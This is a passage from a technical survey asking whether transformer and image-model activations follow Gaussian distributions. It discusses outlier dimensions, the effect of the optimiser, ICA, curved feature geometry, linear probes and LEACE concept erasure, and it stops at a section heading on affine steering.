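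Massive activations are rarer and much larger. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found individual values as much as 100,000 times larger than others. In Llama-2-7B they occur in only two coordinates, 1415 and 2533, at the starting token and at the first full stop or line break. Their size hardly depends on the input, and they act as constant bias terms. The working definition in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) requires that the largest value exceed 100 and be at least 1,000 times the median magnitude. Massive activations appear within a single layer in some models and build up over many layers in others. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that after they appear, the whole activation at that token keeps nearly the same direction across later layers and different inputs.

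Kaul and colleagues distinguish coordinates that are large at every position from the most extreme values, which occur at the first token. This matters for a Gaussian fit because a coordinate that is large at every token may just have a large mean, as in the example above. But if a coordinate is huge at one token in 256 and ordinary at the rest, its kurtosis over all tokens can reach about 254. Leaving out the first token solves the problem if the spike occurs only there, but in Llama-2-7B the spikes at full stops and line breaks would remain.

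Kaliaperumal (2026), in *Activation Outliers in Transformer Quantization*, measured how outliers grow with depth in BERT-base, an older 110-million-parameter model, after fine-tuning on a yes-or-no task about whether a sentence answers a question. "Energy" here means the sum of squared values:

| Layer | Kurtosis | Energy in the top 1% of coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 9 | 15% |
| 2 | 41 | 29% |
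| 4 | 73 | 37% |
| 10 | 135 | 49% |
| 11 | 271 | 55% |

These statistics come from 64 validation examples and one training run. Energy also includes each coordinate's mean, so the top 1% of coordinates (about eight) need not hold 55% of the variance. Kaliaperumal defines kurtosis only as the standardised fourth moment, but values this high suggest it was computed over all coordinates pooled together. If one coordinate held that 55% of the energy with the same magnitude at every token, the pooled kurtosis would be about 233. To reach 271, the large values would have to vary in magnitude between tokens, so constant offsets alone probably do not explain the result.

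The model also depends on these huge values. Kaliaperumal stored the weights and activations as 8-bit integers, which reduced accuracy from 89.7% to 54.3% because a few huge values stretched the numerical range. Clipping the range at the 99.9th percentile gave 50.5%, about the same as guessing.

### Anthropic's test for a privileged basis

Outlier dimensions are surprising because nothing in the design of the residual stream makes any coordinate special. Elhage and colleagues turned this into a test. If the axes were still arbitrary after training, each feature should point in a random direction. In many dimensions, the entries of a random direction look like independent draws from a normal distribution. Sums of normal variables are normal, so an activation that is a sum of such features should also have normal-looking entries, with a within-token kurtosis close to 3.

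In the trained model, the average kurtosis over many tokens was far above 3, but it fell to almost exactly 3 after one fixed random rotation of the same activations. The original axes are therefore special, or "privileged".

The result after rotation does not show that the activation distribution is Gaussian. A random rotation makes the entries of almost any single vector look normal, so a network that produced the same activation for every input would also have a kurtosis of 3. Elhage and colleagues note that their argument is about individual vectors, not the distribution of vectors.

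They then looked for the cause, starting with LayerNorm, which rescales activations before each block, because it has a separate learned factor for each coordinate. Using one shared factor instead left the tails as heavy or slightly heavier. They also considered rounding in computer arithmetic, since adding numbers of very different sizes loses precision. But randomly rotating the whole trained model changed its loss by less than a different random seed would.

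Two other models were trained with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the blocks. Both performed as well as the original and had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3 in the residual stream. In the model that used the same rotation everywhere, the heavy tails reappeared in the axes the blocks used. In the model that used a different rotation at each read and write, only small tails remained. The outliers therefore seem to depend on many layers sharing the same axes, and models can perform well without these outliers.

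This left Adam, the usual training algorithm, as the main suspected cause. Adam scales the update to each weight using running averages of that weight's own gradients, so its behaviour depends on the choice of axes. Elhage and colleagues did not claim to have proved that Adam was the cause.

### Is Adam responsible?

Kaul and colleagues tested this by training GPT-2-style models with different optimisers. Within-token kurtosis was about 140 with Adam and 70 with RMSProp, both of which scale each weight's update separately. It was about 3 with plain stochastic gradient descent, but that model was also the worst at predicting text, so it might have lacked outliers only because it had learned less.

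Their next experiment largely answers this objection. They designed OrthoAdam, which rotates the gradients before applying Adam's scaling, and combined it with a change to attention that lets a head attend to nothing instead of defaulting to the first token. Together these reduced kurtosis from 1,657 to 3.1 without making the models worse. The attention change alone had not removed the outliers. This is strong evidence that Adam's scaling along the coordinate axes is a main cause of outlier dimensions, but within-token kurtosis doesn't show whether each coordinate became normal over inputs.

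Other evidence mostly supports this. *S2D* (2026) reviews several earlier studies and concludes that the extreme magnitudes are mainly by-products of optimisation. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) found that the optimiser had a much weaker effect when it compared Adam with Muon, which rescales each update as a whole matrix, during language model compression. Activation kurtosis was lower with Muon on four benchmarks, slightly higher on two and practically the same on two. The optimiser may matter less during compression because outlier dimensions emerge early in pretraining (*Mitigating the Impact of Outlier Channels for Language Model Quantization*, 2024). The architectural changes in *Towards Fully FP8 GEMM LLM Training at Scale* (2025) also reduced kurtosis, by up to orders of magnitude at some sites.

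These results are compatible with the damage that clipping or deleting outliers causes, because a network can come to rely on outliers that a differently trained network would not need.

### Reports of near-Gaussian activations

The inputs to the attention and MLP blocks look much closer to normal. *Prox* (2026) found that MLP blocks have Gaussian-like inputs and Laplacian-like internal states, as in the Llama-3-8B histograms described earlier.

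*Training-Free Activation Sparsity in Large Language Models* notes that multiplying a Gaussian vector by an independent Gaussian matrix gives a generalised Laplace distribution, but does not claim that this explains the Laplacian shape. This is probably not the cause, because with d inputs each output has excess kurtosis 6/d, about 0.0015 at d = 4,096, compared with 3 for an ordinary Laplace distribution. A more likely cause in the MLP blocks is that Llama multiplies two projections of the input, after passing one of them through a nonlinearity. Even without the nonlinearity, the product of two independent standard normals has excess kurtosis 6 and a sharp peak at zero.

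*Expected Attention* overlaid Gaussian curves on histograms of hidden states and queries from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma3-12B. A token's query is the vector that the model compares with the stored "key" vectors of earlier tokens to compute how much the token attends to each. The queries looked clearly bell-shaped, even in models that normalise them after the linear projection.

The method uses this shape to predict how strongly future queries will attend to a stored key k. If queries have h coordinates, mean μ and covariance Σ, and are Gaussian, then the average of exp(q·k/√h) is

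exp(μ·k/√h + kᵀΣk/(2h)).

The formula requires q·k to be Gaussian for each key, and a histogram of query values can't show whether it is. Because the formula averages exponentials, its result also depends heavily on the upper tail. If the scaled score q·k/√h has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the average of its exponential is 1.65 for a Gaussian and 2 for a Laplace distribution. At a standard deviation of 1.3, the averages are 2.3 and 6.5. The predictions nevertheless correlated strongly with the observed attention. The method only has to rank keys and discard the lowest, so it can work well even if the predicted values are wrong.

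*Spark Transformer* (You, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used the Gaussian shape of pre-activations to keep only about 8% of the 13,824 neurons in each MLP block active for any token in a variant of Google's Gemma-2 2B. Sorting the neurons would have been slow, so the method calculated the mean and standard deviation of the token's pre-activations and set a threshold 1.4 standard deviations above the mean, because 8% of a normal distribution lies above that point. The share of active neurons stayed close to 8% until the end of training, and histograms at four depths and two token positions closely followed the fitted normal curves.

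Hitting the 8% target is weak evidence about the tails. With the same threshold, 7.3% of the neurons would activate if their values followed a logistic distribution, and 6.9% if they followed a Laplace distribution. The measurements also compare neurons with one another within each token, so any single neuron could still have a very different distribution across inputs.

Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, came closest to measuring one coordinate at a time. Their "neurons" are coordinates of the residual stream, mostly in the second-to-last layer. In Llama-3.2-3B and GPT-2, they recorded activations at the token where the model predicts a text's category, such as sports or business, and calculated statistics for each coordinate within each category. On five datasets, average kurtosis was 3.2 to 4.0 in Llama and 3.0 to 3.9 in GPT-2, and skewness was close to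 zero.

They also reported that at least 91% of coordinates passed a test of practical normality, but this test is very lenient, allowing a gap of up to 0.1 between the observed and normal cumulative curves. A Laplace distribution, with kurtosis 6, would pass easily because its largest gap is about 0.06. The kurtosis figures are stronger evidence, though averages can hide a minority of heavy-tailed coordinates. The Llama analysis also included only texts the model had classified correctly, which may have removed unusual activations.

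### Reconciling the measurements

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what each study measured:

| Source | Site | Values compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 GPT-2 survey | Residual stream | All coordinates over a sequence | Bell-shaped with extreme outliers |
| 2024 follow-up | Residual stream | All coordinates, one subject and attribute | Mostly logistic-type or t-distributed |
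| Elhage and colleagues | Residual stream | Coordinates within one token | Kurtosis far above 3, but 3 after rotation |
| Kaliaperumal | BERT layers | Probably all coordinates | Kurtosis 9 to 271 |
| *Training-Free Activation Sparsity in Large Language Models* | Inputs to blocks; states inside them | All coordinates | Gaussian-like; Laplacian-like |
| *Expected Attention* | Hidden states and queries | Probably all coordinates | Gaussian-like with a few outliers |
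| You and colleagues | MLP pre-activations | Neurons within one token | Close to Gaussian |
| Haider and colleagues | Residual stream, one token per text | One coordinate within one category | Average kurtosis 3.0 to 4.0 |

The difference between the residual stream and the inputs to the blocks probably comes from normalisation. Before each block, Llama divides the activation by its root-mean-square value and multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor. The division removes differences in scale between tokens, which would otherwise make the tails heavier. The learned factors can shrink outlier dimensions. The 2023 survey found that in one block of GPT-2-medium, these factors clustered around 0.45, and most of the unusual ones were closer to zero.

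Different treatment of constant offsets could explain why two studies seem to disagree about how kurtosis changes with depth. Kaliaperumal found that kurtosis rises sharply in later layers of BERT, while Haider and colleagues found that it moves towards 3 in later layers of GPT-2. The studies used different models, but both trends could occur in the same one. Per-coordinate kurtosis subtracts each coordinate's mean, so a growing constant offset doesn't affect it, but the same offset can greatly increase pooled kurtosis. Recording one token near the end of each text also avoids the spikes at the first token.

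Separating inputs by category can also hide heavy tails. Suppose a coordinate is normal with variance 1 within each category, but its mean is 5 higher for a category that makes up 1% of the text. Its kurtosis is 3 within each category and about 6.7 overall. If the two categories were equally common and their means differed by 2, the overall kurtosis would be 2.5, less than a Gaussian's. Haider and colleagues emphasise that categories often occupy different ranges of a coordinate's values, but the separation is weaker in Llama. On the emotion dataset, the two categories overlapped by more than 75% in 42% of the pairwise comparisons, and by less than 25% in only 4%.

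None of the studies in the table reports the kurtosis of each coordinate over ordinary, unsorted text with the massive activations excluded. This measurement would take little compute and would show whether the tails in the pooled histograms come from individual coordinates or only from differences between them.

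## Is the joint distribution of a layer Gaussian?

Even if every coordinate turned out to be exactly normal over inputs, the activations might not be jointly Gaussian. Rosenthal's pair of variables shows this in two dimensions, and thousands of coordinates leave room for much more structure that no single histogram can reveal. A single Gaussian rules out:

- clusters, because a Gaussian has only one peak
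- sparse directions, along which most activations are near zero and a few are very large
- curved sets, such as a ring with an empty centre
- uncorrelated coordinates that tend to be extreme on the same inputs

A joint Gaussian also limits how often coordinates are extreme together. If two jointly Gaussian coordinates have a correlation of 0.5 and one is in its top 1%, the other is in its own top 1% about 13% of the time. For the top 0.1%, this falls to about 5%, and it approaches zero at more extreme thresholds. In the earlier scale mixture, where one vector in ten is three times its usual length, the coordinates are uncorrelated. But when one coordinate is more than four standard deviations from its mean, any other coordinate has a 7% chance of being that far out too, compared with 0.006% in a Gaussian with the same covariance matrix.

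### Normal coordinates in a non-Gaussian cloud

*Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy* (Ahnouch and Elaachak, 2026) re-examined evidence that the output vectors of CLIP, a network that matches images with captions, are Gaussian after whitening. Earlier researchers had tested each whitened coordinate on groups of 250 images, and about 98% of the tests found no departure from normality. Ahnouch and Elaachak got nearly the same pass rate when they tested their own 5,000 images in groups of that size. When they tested all 5,000 together, only 26% of the coordinates passed, compared with 96% for a true Gaussian. They calculated that for a scale mixture with a small excess kurtosis γ, this test typically starts to reject normality at around 216/γ² samples. The coordinates had an average excess kurtosis of 0.44, so groups of 250 were too small to reveal it.

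They then compared the images with two synthetic datasets that had the same mean and covariance matrix. One was Gaussian, and the other was spherical after whitening, meaning it had the real data's distribution of lengths but uniformly random directions.

| | Real images | Gaussian | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of Mahalanobis distance | 5.99 | 1.02 | 4.78 |
| Excess kurtosis along CLIP's own axes | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
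| Excess kurtosis along principal axes | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| Correlation of distance with alignment to the leading axis | −0.45 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Along CLIP's own axes, the coordinates are almost perfectly normal, but their distances from the mean vary about six times as much as a Gaussian's would, so the joint distribution is not Gaussian. It is also not just a scale mixture of round Gaussians, because its kurtosis differs between axes, and such a mixture would have the same kurtosis along every axis. The same was true of five other image encoders, including one trained without text.

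Ahnouch and Elaachak propose that this happens because the values along the low-variance directions grow and shrink together from one image to the next. If m whitened directions share a random variance with mean 1 and variance V, each direction has excess kurtosis of only 3V, but the variance of the sum of their squares is 1 + V(1 + m/2) times what it would be for a Gaussian. With V = 0.1 and m = 600, the excess kurtosis is only 0.3, but the variance of the sum is 31 times the Gaussian value. In the CLIP model, the squared lengths in two separate halves of the low-variance directions had a correlation of 0.76, compared with −0.08 for the Gaussian.

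These vectors represent whole images and captions, so they are only indirect evidence about language models. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) tests the residual stream directly by comparing two linear approximations to what a layer adds to it. One is the best linear prediction of the layer's output from its input, and the other is the average slope of the output with respect to the input. By Stein's lemma, the two are equal if the input is Gaussian.

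A one-dimensional example shows why the average slope and the least-squares slope can differ when the input is not Gaussian. Let x have mean 0 and variance 1, and suppose a layer computes x³. The average slope is 3, because the slope at x is 3x² and x² averages 1. The least-squares slope is the average of x⁴, which is the kurtosis of x. This is also 3 for a Gaussian, but for the scale mixture it is 8.3, almost three times the average slope.

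The two approximations had a cosine similarity of 0.44 on real residual-stream states and 0.98 on synthetic states with the same mean and covariance. The difference must therefore come from other aspects of the distribution's shape. The comparison doesn't show which aspects, but a few massive activations might contribute much of the difference.

### A whitened Gaussian has no special directions

If activations are exactly Gaussian, a whitened activation z has the density

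p(z) = (2π)^(−d/2) · exp(−½‖z‖²),

which depends only on the length of z. Rotating the cloud changes no lengths, so it leaves the distribution exactly as it was, and the projection onto every direction is standard normal. A method that examines only the shape of this cloud would therefore have no reason to prefer a direction that tracks whether the text is in French to a random one.

Before whitening, the covariance matrix distinguishes the principal axes from other directions. A layer with d coordinates has at most d of these axes, all at right angles, and only their variance sets them apart. Researchers who train sparse autoencoders usually look for many more than d features, so most of those features can't be principal axes.

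This argument limits what the shape of the cloud can reveal, but a Gaussian cloud could still contain features. The next layer could use one particular direction, and a researcher with labelled examples could find it. Non-Gaussianity alone doesn't single out a direction either, since a spherical scale mixture has the same distribution along every direction. The shape is useful evidence when some directions look much less Gaussian than others.

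### Searching for the least Gaussian directions

*ICA Lens* searches for such directions with independent component analysis (ICA). For each layer of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base, it takes one million activations, divides each by its length, subtracts the mean and whitens the result. It then looks for a rotation whose coordinates are as non-Gaussian as possible, scoring each coordinate by the average log cosh of its values, which is less sensitive to extreme values than kurtosis is. If the activations were exactly Gaussian, every rotation would score the same apart from sampling noise.

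Dividing by length first was largely a practical measure. Without it, the search met its strict stopping rule in only 2 of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers. With it, 8 layers met the rule, and 10 met a looser rule that lets up to 5% of components remain unstable. The division also removes differences in length between tokens, so those differences can't explain why the components are non-Gaussian. But a first token with a massive activation would still point in an unusual direction, and might account for a component or two.

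The study then projected the length-normalised activations onto three sets of directions and measured excess kurtosis. Excess kurtosis was close to zero for 32,768 random directions per layer, as the random-projection theorem would suggest. It was clearly higher for the directions that public sparse autoencoders add together to rebuild activations, and highest for the ICA components. This order held across layers in all three models.

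ICA was almost certain to rank first, because it searches for non-Gaussian directions. It can find them even in Gaussian noise. In a sample of n whitened activations from a d-dimensional Gaussian, the direction through any single activation has an excess kurtosis of about d²/n, because that activation lies about √d standard deviations from the mean. With a million activations, this is about 0.6 for GPT-2 Small (d = 768) and 5.3 for Gemma (d = 2,304). Running ICA on a Gaussian sample with the same covariance as the activations would therefore have given a better baseline than random directions.

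The GPT-2 components that the paper describes in detail have excess kurtosis between 23 and 298, far above this noise level. The sparse autoencoder result is also more informative, because those networks are trained for accurate and sparse reconstruction, not directly for high kurtosis. Sparsity tends to produce heavy tails, so the result is partly expected, but a sparse autoencoder couldn't have found such heavy-tailed directions if the activations had been Gaussian.

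### Are the least Gaussian directions easier to interpret?

The component with excess kurtosis 298 responds to the word "after". An on-or-off signal with that kurtosis would be on for about 0.3% of tokens. In "I went outside to play after I finished my homework", the component's score at "after" was −22.4 (the sign of an ICA component is arbitrary), and replacing the word with "when" changed the score to −1.0. A component with excess kurtosis 31 responds to discussion of video games, and one with excess kurtosis 23 responds to repeated section headings.

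*ICA Lens* checked whether such examples were typical by randomly drawing 50 components from each model, among those on which the search had converged. Annotators studied each component's highest-scoring passages, proposed a label and tested it on new prompts. They gave 127 of the 150 components a high-confidence label and judged 8 unclear. A second expert tested the 127 labels with fresh prompts and found 121 supported and 6 partly supported. This is good evidence that the components are interpretable, but the audit didn't include random directions for comparison, so it doesn't show how much non-Gaussianity helps.

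The paper offers a partial explanation for the link. For each component, it measured how much text is needed to reproduce a strong response, starting with the target token alone and adding earlier tokens up to a total of 11. Components with higher kurtosis needed less text, with rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50 in the three models. Components that respond to one word or short phrase are easier to explain from their top examples than those that depend on a longer passage. Kurtosis may therefore partly measure how easy a direction is to label, so researchers who keep only the highest-kurtosis directions could miss features that depend on broad context.

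A comparison of ICA with principal component analysis (PCA), which ranks directions by variance, uses no human labels. The task was to classify texts, for example by news topic, using only a few components. ICA consistently did better than PCA in all three models. PCA uses only the covariance matrix, so this suggests that the shape of the distribution contains useful information about concepts that the covariance matrix leaves out.

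### Features that are extreme together

*Why CNN Features Are not Gaussian* (Chapman and Farvardin, 2024) examined joint extremes more directly in image classifiers. It studied three convolutional networks, which apply small learned filters across an image, on four datasets. Chapman and Farvardin fitted several standard distributions to the non-zero values of each feature. After the first layer, the Gaussian fitted very poorly, and the Weibull and gamma distributions fitted best. This is partly because the non-zero values that ReLU leaves are all positive, so they could hardly follow a full bell curve.

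The tails are more informative. Chapman and Farvardin fitted a Weibull distribution to the top 1% of values and summarised its tail with a parameter θ, where 0.5 corresponds to a Gaussian-like tail, 1 to an exponential one and larger values to longer tails. In ResNet-18, θ increased from layer to layer, except for a sharp drop in the last layer on the two easier datasets. They presumably estimated θ under a standard convention in which the tail falls like exp(−x^(1/θ)), since this matches their thresholds. Their printed formula instead makes θ a rate, which would depend on the units of measurement.

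They then studied pairs of features using a copula, which is the joint distribution of several variables after each value is replaced by its percentile rank. A copula shows how the variables depend on one another, regardless of the shape of each variable's histogram.

The copula of two uncorrelated, jointly Gaussian variables is flat. In ResNet-18, the copulas of random feature pairs were denser in the corner where both ranks are high, in every layer after the first two. The features were nearly unrelated over their ordinary range but tended to reach their highest values together. Chapman and Farvardin suggest that one meaningful part of an image may strongly activate several features.

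Dependence between features may be small overall. On the paper's scale, two independent features would have a loss of 1.386, and the best copula model's losses after the input layer range from 1.371 to 1.382. (An appendix mentions groups of four features, but these figures look like scores for pairs.) A small average effect is compatible with strong dependence among the highest values. Those values matter for classification, since zeroing them destroyed the classifier's accuracy, while zeroing low values did little harm.

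### Clusters and curves in language models

Cai, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Isotropy in the Contextual Embedding Space*, found isolated clusters and low-dimensional curved surfaces in the activations of BERT and similar models. *A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy in Contextual Embedding Space* (2021) cites work in which parts of speech, types of name and senses of a word form separate clusters. It found that the clusters don't all have the same dominant directions, so a single covariance matrix averages over groups with different shapes. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, fitted mixtures of up to 32,000 Gaussians to Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, and found some regions as narrow as a single word and others as broad as films.

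Some concepts form circles in activation space. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, grouped the directions in sparse autoencoders by similarity and rebuilt activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week and the months each formed a circle in calendar order. Experiments that altered the circles indicated that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use them to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday.

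They call a multi-dimensional feature reducible if, after some rotation and shift, it splits into independent parts or into parts that are never active together. Every multivariate Gaussian is reducible, because rotating it to its principal axes makes its coordinates uncorrelated and therefore independent, so an irreducible feature can't be Gaussian. For example, a Gaussian fitted to seven evenly spaced points on a circle would be densest at the centre, where there are no points, and would put 22% of its samples within half a radius of the centre.

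The circle may be less continuous than it looks. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested whether any activations in Llama-3.1-8B lie on the arcs between days. Time of day might be encoded there, since late Monday is close to Tuesday. But stating a clock time moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the ring, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Pushing an activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Uncertainty between two days mostly moved activations towards the centre, leaving the arc between the days largely empty. The activations therefore look more like seven clusters in a circle than a continuous ring, though neither arrangement is Gaussian.

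Gupta and colleagues also show how context can hide this structure. In about 33,000 excerpts from web text, activations for the same day were scattered around their centre by 0.65 of the ring's radius, while the centres of neighbouring days were 0.90 of the radius apart. They then replaced the day in each excerpt with each of the other six, and subtracted the average of the seven activations from each one. This reduced the scatter to 0.23 and left seven distinct clusters. Most of the original scatter came from context shifting the activations for all seven days together. Raw activations can therefore form a fairly smooth cloud even when the concept they encode is discrete.

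Weekdays are discrete, so quantities with many values are a better place to look for true curves. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* describes earlier work in which three mid-sized models arranged whole numbers on a helix with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) reports that models represent the number of characters so far in a line on a curve that ripples through several dimensions. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) found a helix-like curve for the same quantity in Llama-3.1-8B. That curve connects the average activation for each count, so individual activations may be scattered around it, as they are around the weekday centres.

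### Could a Gaussian still describe most of the variation?

A Gaussian may still describe the bulk of the distribution, in the sense that activations look Gaussian along most directions. The random projections in *ICA Lens* and the bell-shaped histograms in *Expected Attention* support this. But random directions are a weak test, so these results are little evidence about the directions that encode concepts.

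The choice of optimiser may affect how far the reply holds. *Sliding Networks* trained a small network on AND, OR and XOR, and plotted its residual activations against the sensitivity of its output to them. The joint distributions were approximately Gaussian after training with stochastic gradient descent or a whole-matrix optimiser, but visibly non-Gaussian after training with Adam. This fits the evidence that Adam causes outlier dimensions, although a toy network is a weak guide to large models.

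"The bulk" could also mean the directions with the most variance, and image encoders give some support for treating those as Gaussian. In the CLIP and SigLIP models that Ahnouch and Elaachak analysed, the high-variance directions contributed about as much to the variation in squared whitened length as they would under a Gaussian, and nearly all the excess came from low-variance directions. DINOv2 was an exception, with heavy tails in its high-variance directions too. Language models might not follow the CLIP and SigLIP pattern, because massive activations can supply much of their variance.

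A more promising reply is that activations are Gaussian within one class or context, even if they aren't overall. Haider and colleagues found that individual coordinates have a kurtosis of 3.0 to 4.0 within text categories, which supports this for each coordinate separately. *Semantic Volume* (2025) tests the joint shape using sets of related text embeddings, such as variants of one query. It reduces their dimension with PCA, then compares the squared Mahalanobis distances in each set with a chi-squared distribution. It counts a set as highly Gaussian if its score is above 0.8, and 90.5% of query sets and 71.4% of response sets meet this criterion.

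This is weaker support than it sounds, because the distances in each set are calculated from that set's own mean and covariance matrix, which fixes the average squared distance whatever the distribution. If the score is a correlation between sorted distances and chi-squared quantiles, 0.8 is also easy to reach, because two sorted lists nearly always correlate strongly. The mixture that Shafran and colleagues fitted assumes that each region is Gaussian, so it doesn't show that the regions are Gaussian. Running ICA on the activations for one word or topic would be a stronger test, especially if the results were compared with those from a Gaussian sample with the same covariance.

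The reply is also easier to defend for narrower classes, because each contains less structure. A class such as "sports articles" still contains different words, positions and topics, which can form their own clusters. Splitting it further may make each part more Gaussian, but each part then needs its own mean and perhaps its own covariance matrix, so this doesn't help a method that fits one Gaussian to the whole layer.

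## Which methods need only the mean and covariance?

A method that summarises a layer by one mean μ and one covariance matrix Σ can be sound even if the activations are far from Gaussian. The average of any linear or quadratic function of an activation x depends only on μ and Σ. For example, the score aᵀx has mean aᵀμ and variance aᵀΣa for any distribution with that mean and covariance. A guarantee that concerns only such averages therefore holds for all of these distributions. If the activations are Gaussian, stronger conclusions are possible, usually about probabilities or nonlinear classifiers.

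### Linear probes

A linear probe classifies activations, for example into true and false statements, by projecting them onto one direction w and applying a threshold. Suppose both classes are Gaussian, with means μ₀ and μ₁ and the same covariance matrix Σ. The best possible classifier compares the two densities. In the logarithm of their ratio, the terms that are quadratic in x cancel:

log(p₁(x)/p₀(x)) = (μ₁ − μ₀)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ x + constant.

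The best direction is therefore w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), and no nonlinear classifier can do better. If the two covariance matrices differ, the quadratic terms remain and the best boundary is curved.

This method is called linear discriminant analysis, and *Singularity of Data Analytic Operations* (2013) describes its derivation as assuming normal classes with equal covariance matrices. But a criterion due to the statistician Ronald Fisher, which *Covariance Supervised Principal Component Analysis* (2025) sets out, gives the same direction without assuming any shape. For two classes, it maximises

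(wᵀ(μ₁ − μ₀))² / (wᵀΣw),

the squared gap between the average scores divided by the variance of the score within a class. Substituting v = Σ^(1/2)w and u = Σ^(−1/2)(μ₁ − μ₀) turns this into (vᵀu)²/‖v‖², which is largest when v is parallel to u. That again gives w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀). The maximum is Δ², where Δ is the Mahalanobis distance between the two means.

If the classes are Gaussian, their means and covariance also determine the probe's error rate. With Δ = 4 and a threshold halfway between the two average scores, the probe misclassifies 2.3% of each class. For other distributions with the same means and covariances, Cantelli's inequality guarantees only that the error is at most 1/(1 + Δ²/4), or 20%. A nonlinear classifier might also do much better on those distributions.

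Marks and Tegmark (2023) used this kind of probe on LLaMA-2 models in *The Geometry of Truth*. Their simplest "mass-mean" probe uses the direction θ = μ₁ − μ₀, from the average activation for false statements to the average for true ones. When the test data come from the same distribution as the training data, they instead use the discriminant direction Σ⁻¹θ, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations after subtracting each class's mean. The correction helps when an unrelated feature varies a lot and points partly along θ, because Σ⁻¹ tilts the probe away from that feature.

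They also prove that for Gaussian classes with equal covariance and unlimited data, logistic regression finds the same direction. The probe itself can be used without assuming that the classes are Gaussian.

The best direction for classifying activations may not be the best one for changing them. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on statements about cities, then added the resulting directions to activations for false statements about Spanish words. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means the model became as confident in the false statements as in true ones. In LLaMA-2-13B, the mass-mean direction θ scored 0.77 and logistic regression scored 0.13. In the 70B model, the scores were 0.58 and 0.55. The gap in the 13B model isn't evidence against Gaussian activations, because even on Gaussian data logistic regression would find Σ⁻¹θ, which can point well away from θ.

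A method that uses only the mean and covariance can still need a lot of data to estimate them. LLaMA-2-13B's activations have 5,120 coordinates, but one of the datasets has only 1,980 statements, so the estimated covariance matrix has no inverse. The corrected probe then needs a workaround such as a pseudoinverse, which ignores directions in which the sample does not vary.

### Concept erasure

Researchers sometimes remove a concept from a model's activations to test whether the model was using it. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that the following are equivalent, provided the activations have a finite mean:

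- No linear predictor of the concept achieves a lower average loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss function.
- Every class has the same mean activation.
- Every coordinate has zero covariance with every class label.

When the class means are equal, no linear predictor can beat a constant under a convex loss. Because the loss is convex, a predictor's average loss over a class is at least the loss at its average prediction for that class. For a linear predictor, that average is the prediction at the class mean, which is the same for every class. A constant predictor that always outputs this value therefore does at least as well.

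LEACE is the affine map (a linear map plus a shift) that makes the class means equal with the smallest mean squared change to the activations. For two classes whose means differ by δ, it simplifies to

r(x) = x − δ · (δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)) / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ),

where μ and Σ describe both classes pooled. The map measures each activation along the discriminant direction and subtracts the corresponding multiple of δ.

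Using the covariance matrix limits the side effects of erasing a concept. When Belrose and colleagues used it to erase part-of-speech information from the input to every block of LLaMA-7B, the model's loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. The loss rose to 3.24 with an earlier method that also equalises the means but ignores correlations between coordinates. It stayed at 0.69 when random directions were erased instead.

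The restriction to convex losses matters because a linear score can still rank the classes, as measured by AUROC, when their means are equal (He, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Erasing the Wrong Thing*). Suppose one class always scores 0, and the other scores −1 nine times in ten and 9 otherwise. Both means are 0, so logistic regression gives the score zero weight. But a threshold at −0.5 classifies 95% of examples correctly when the classes are equally common. If the scores were normal within each class, equal means would imply an AUROC of exactly 0.5.

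LEACE's guarantee does not cover nonlinear probes, which is a bigger limitation. For example, if one class is standard normal and the other is +1 or −1 with equal probability, both have mean 0 and variance 1, so LEACE changes nothing. Yet a probe that checks whether |x| is within 0.01 of 1 identifies every member of the second class and misclassifies only about 1% of the first.

If both classes are instead Gaussian with the same covariance matrix, making their means equal makes the two distributions identical, so no probe can separate them. This argument needs both assumptions. If one Gaussian class is wider than the other, a probe that squares its input can still tell them apart after erasure. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that defeating nonlinear probes in general, without destroying other information, is intractable unless the process that generated the data is known in detail.

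Equal means over a whole dataset don't imply equal means within subgroups either. In a study of chest X-ray embeddings, which hospitals might share to help detect a collapsed lung, He and colleagues wanted to hide whether the patient had a chest tube. In their data, 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the others. Suppose a linear score is on average one unit higher when the lung has collapsed and carries no further information about tubes. Its average then differs by 0.77 between images with and without a tube. Global erasure removes any such difference, so a linear score that still detects collapsed lungs afterward must carry some information about tubes among patients with the same diagnosis. The experiments confirmed that tubes remained detectable within diagnosis groups after LEACE.

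That argument needs only means. By also assuming that the score is normal with equal variance in all four groups, He and colleagues predict how much erasure reduces accuracy. For example, suppose the score detects collapsed lungs with an AUROC of 0.90 among patients with the same tube status. After erasure, their formula gives an AUROC of about 0.62 for comparing patients who have both a collapsed lung and a tube with patients who have neither. Across 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces, the predicted losses tracked the measured ones. The prediction requires only one score to be roughly normal, which is a much weaker assumption than a joint Gaussian.

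### Affine steering

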